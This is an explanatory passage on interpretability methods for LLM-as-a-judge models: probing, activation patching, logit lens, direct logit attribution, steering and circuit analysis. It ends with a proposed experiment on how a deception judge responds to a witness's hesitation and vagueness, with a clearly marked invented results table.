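The comparison with random directions is especially important for grammatical relations, where Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions. Deleting 738 random ones harmed word prediction nearly as much, so the drop to 7.1% is little evidence that the model uses grammatical relations. In another control, they gave the model the deleted property back as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for the other properties in the table but only to 73.8% for grammatical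 relations, so deleting grammatical relations had removed other information too.

The results in the table come from a setting in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The information a model uses can therefore depend on its task. A researcher studying a judge should record and change its activations while it is deciding whether the witness lied, not while it is summarising her statement.

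Deleting all information about hesitation also leaves an activation that no ordinary statement would produce. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes the encoded information instead of erasing it. Applied to witness statements, this method would make the activation of a hesitant statement resemble that of a fluent one.

### Better information inside than in the verdict

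The largest study of judges' activations asks whether a judge that picks the wrong answer has the information to pick the right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 open models from 21 families, including 50 that compared pairs of answers. They separate three claims:

- Decodability: a probe can predict from the activations which answer people preferred.
- Causal influence: changing the activations changes the verdict.
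- Causal use: the judge used the information that the probe found when it formed its own verdict.

The main test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, in which the answer that looks better is actually worse. The table gives average agreement with human labels for the 50 judges.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | 0.483 |
| Judge's verdict, averaged over both orders of the answers | 0.456 |
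| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.846 |
| Probe after removal of nine surface features | 0.686 |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The activations contained information about the better answer beyond the features Mukherjee and Sitaram measured. Much of the probe's success could come from learning that the shorter answer is usually right in this collection, but it still scored 0.686 after they removed length, position, formatting and other surface features. On a subset balanced for length, the probe scored 0.684 and the judge's verdicts scored 0.482.

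This doesn't show that the judges had already identified the right answer, because the probe was trained on human labels from the same collection and the judges had to decide without them. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied a probe trained on LLMBar to another collection, it lowered accuracy by 0.29. A probe for lies could have the same weakness. If it were trained on hotel reviews, it might detect whatever distinguishes paid writers from guests in the judge's activations, even if that information doesn't affect the judge's verdict.

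The probes' advantage also depended on the material. Across eight collections, probes beat the raw verdicts by 0.117 on average, but most of the gain came from collections in which length predicted the right answer. The gain had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of a classifier that used only length. On two of the eight, averaging the verdicts over both orders did slightly better than the probe. When the judges scored one answer at a time, probes had no advantage. Most judges of deception also read one statement at a time, so the large gain on LLMBar is a poor guide to how much a probe would help them.

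To test causal influence in 41 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram replaced the activation vector at the verdict position with one from a run in which the two answers had swapped places. This patching typically began to flip the verdict 58% of the way through the layers. They also used a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which label scores highest there. The lens matched the final verdict only at about 91% of the depth. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching worked at an earlier layer than the lens. These depths are approximate, because the researchers tried only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs of answers per judge. Still, someone who used only the lens would start looking for the causes of a verdict at too late a layer.

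They found a similar problem with *direct logit attribution*. Each attention head and other component adds its output to the vector at the verdict position, so a researcher can calculate how much each one directly favours a label:

direct contribution = component's output · (output weights for label A − output weights for label B)

Direct logit attribution ignores anything a component does by changing the input to later components. An attention head in a judge might detect "um" in layer 10 and pass the information to a component in layer 20 that favours "deceptive". Only the later component would get a high score. In the 41 judges, the rank correlation between direct logit attribution and the effect of disabling components was 0.31. Attribution peaked in layer 30, but the causal effects peaked in layer 18. About 82% of the effect of the judges' biases went through later components.

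Disabling components also revealed part of the cause of *position bias*, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Removing the most important heads reduced this bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing heads chosen on one collection reduced it by 51% on others. Removing a direction associated with length from the judges' activations changed a measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Agreement with human labels didn't improve, so removing an irrelevant influence isn't enough to make a judge rely on a better one.

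These experiments show that a probe can decode information about answer quality from a judge's activations and that patching activations can change its verdict, but Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judge uses the decoded information. Showing that certain heads carry position bias doesn't show that a judge used the separate information about answer quality. The poor verdicts on LLMBar suggest that the judges gave that information little weight, or that other features outweighed it. There was also almost no correlation (0.06) between how early a patch could flip a judge's verdict and how much a probe improved on that judge.

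### Steering scores and changing the answer format

Xu and colleagues estimated a steering direction for each kind of irrelevant cue in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Adding the direction to the judge's activations for an unedited answer lowered the answer's score, as the written cue would have. Subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back to near its original level. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

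This is less surprising given how the training examples were chosen. Xu and colleagues estimated each direction from cases where the cue had shifted the score by more than two points. Such a direction may combine "a note says that reviewers disliked this" with "this answer will get a low score", and steering along the second part would lower the score whatever the cue. To test for this, they swapped in the direction for a different cue. The effect was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than with the cue's own direction, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than with a random one. The directions therefore seem to contain both a part specific to each cue and a part they share. Xu and colleagues claim only that a direction is sufficient to change scores, and say that cues may normally bias the judge in some other way.

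A direction for a judge of deception would have the same flaw if it were estimated only from hesitant witnesses whom the judge came to disbelieve. The researcher should estimate it from all matched pairs, including those in which hesitation did not change the judge's verdict.

The format of the verdict can matter too. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the example of Gemma-3-12B, which rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. They looked for the components responsible in five open models that rated grammar, logical inference, similarity, sentiment and the quality of answers. For each connection between two components, they estimated

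importance = gradient at the receiving component · (sender's activation in one run − sender's activation in the other)

where the two runs used texts that deserved opposite ratings. The estimate is a fast approximation to patching every connection separately. When they then actually restored the top 200 connections or fewer, this recovered nearly all of the rating difference in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task.

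Feldhus and colleagues use the term *latent evaluator* for the components that a model uses for both ratings and yes-or-no answers. Disabling these components destroyed the models' ratings. It also harmed their factual knowledge, but usually less than disabling the same number of random components did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accuracy on questions about clinical medicine fell from 78% to 48%, compared with about 20% when random components were disabled. Gemma-3-12B was an exception, with accuracy falling from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% when random components were disabled.

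Feldhus and colleagues also copied the shared components' activations from a prompt that led to a five-star rating into a yes-or-no prompt that normally led to "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed at least 99% of the answers on four of the five tasks. Across all the models, though, it changed more than 90% of answers in only six of 24 combinations and less than 10% in 11. They attribute most of the failures to later components that turn a judgment into a particular word. This fits their finding that steering along a single direction could still change the output. However, they acknowledge that the shared components might encode the judgment differently for different formats. A researcher who explains a "truthful" or "deceptive" label therefore can't assume that the same activations explain a suspicion rating from 1 to 5.

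### An experiment on hesitation and vagueness

The judges in these studies rated answers or compared texts, but none decided whether a speaker was lying. A matching experiment on deception needs an open model that gives its verdict first, so that differences in written reasoning don't change the activations. It also needs the four versions of each statement (plain, hesitant, vague and both), with placebo rewrites and matched lengths. The statements should come from many speakers, with different people for training and testing. Each statement needs separate labels for falsehood, lying, hesitation and the judge's verdict, and there should be enough unusual combinations, such as fluent liars and hesitant truth-tellers, that these properties can be told apart.

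She first measures the effect of hesitation by editing the text, then trains a hesitation probe on matched pairs. If the probe has learned hesitation in general, it should also work on kinds of hesitation it wasn't trained on. For example, she could train it on "um" and "uh" and test it on restarted sentences. Similarly, a vagueness probe trained on statements with missing times and places should detect vagueness in a statement that leaves out names.

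Next, she ablates the probe's direction from the judge's activations on new statements and checks whether the difference between the hesitant and fluent versions shrinks. The table gives invented results for the vague burglary witness.

| Direction removed | Log-odds when fluent | Log-odds when hesitant | Effect of hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Hesitation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
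| Random | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Vagueness | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

Removing the hesitation direction eliminates three-quarters of the effect of hesitation, while removing a random direction changes it little. Removing the vagueness direction also shrinks the effect, but only to the 0.4 that hesitation adds for a witness who isn't vague. This happens because the two cues interact, and it doesn't mean that their directions are the same.

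To get closer to causal use, she can replace only the part of the hesitant activation that lies along the hesitation direction with the corresponding part from the fluent version:

h′ = h(hesitant) + [(h(fluent) − h(hesitant))·u]u

This changes the activation by the amount that hesitation normally changes it, whereas steering uses an amount the researcher picks. If the log-odds fall from 1.4 to nearly 0.2, the direction accounts for most of the text edit's effect. If they fall well below 0.2, or if they change in a judge whose verdicts don't respond to hesitation in the text, the direction probably includes something else. If they don't change, the judge may still use hesitation through another direction, so she should repeat the search as Elazar and colleagues did.

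The same patch can test the reasons the judge gives for its verdict on each witness's statement. The researcher records how far the patch lowers the log-odds for each hesitant witness, then asks the judge, in an unpatched run, why it reached its verdict. If the judge reports the influence of hesitation accurately, it should cite hesitation more often for the witnesses whose log-odds fell most.
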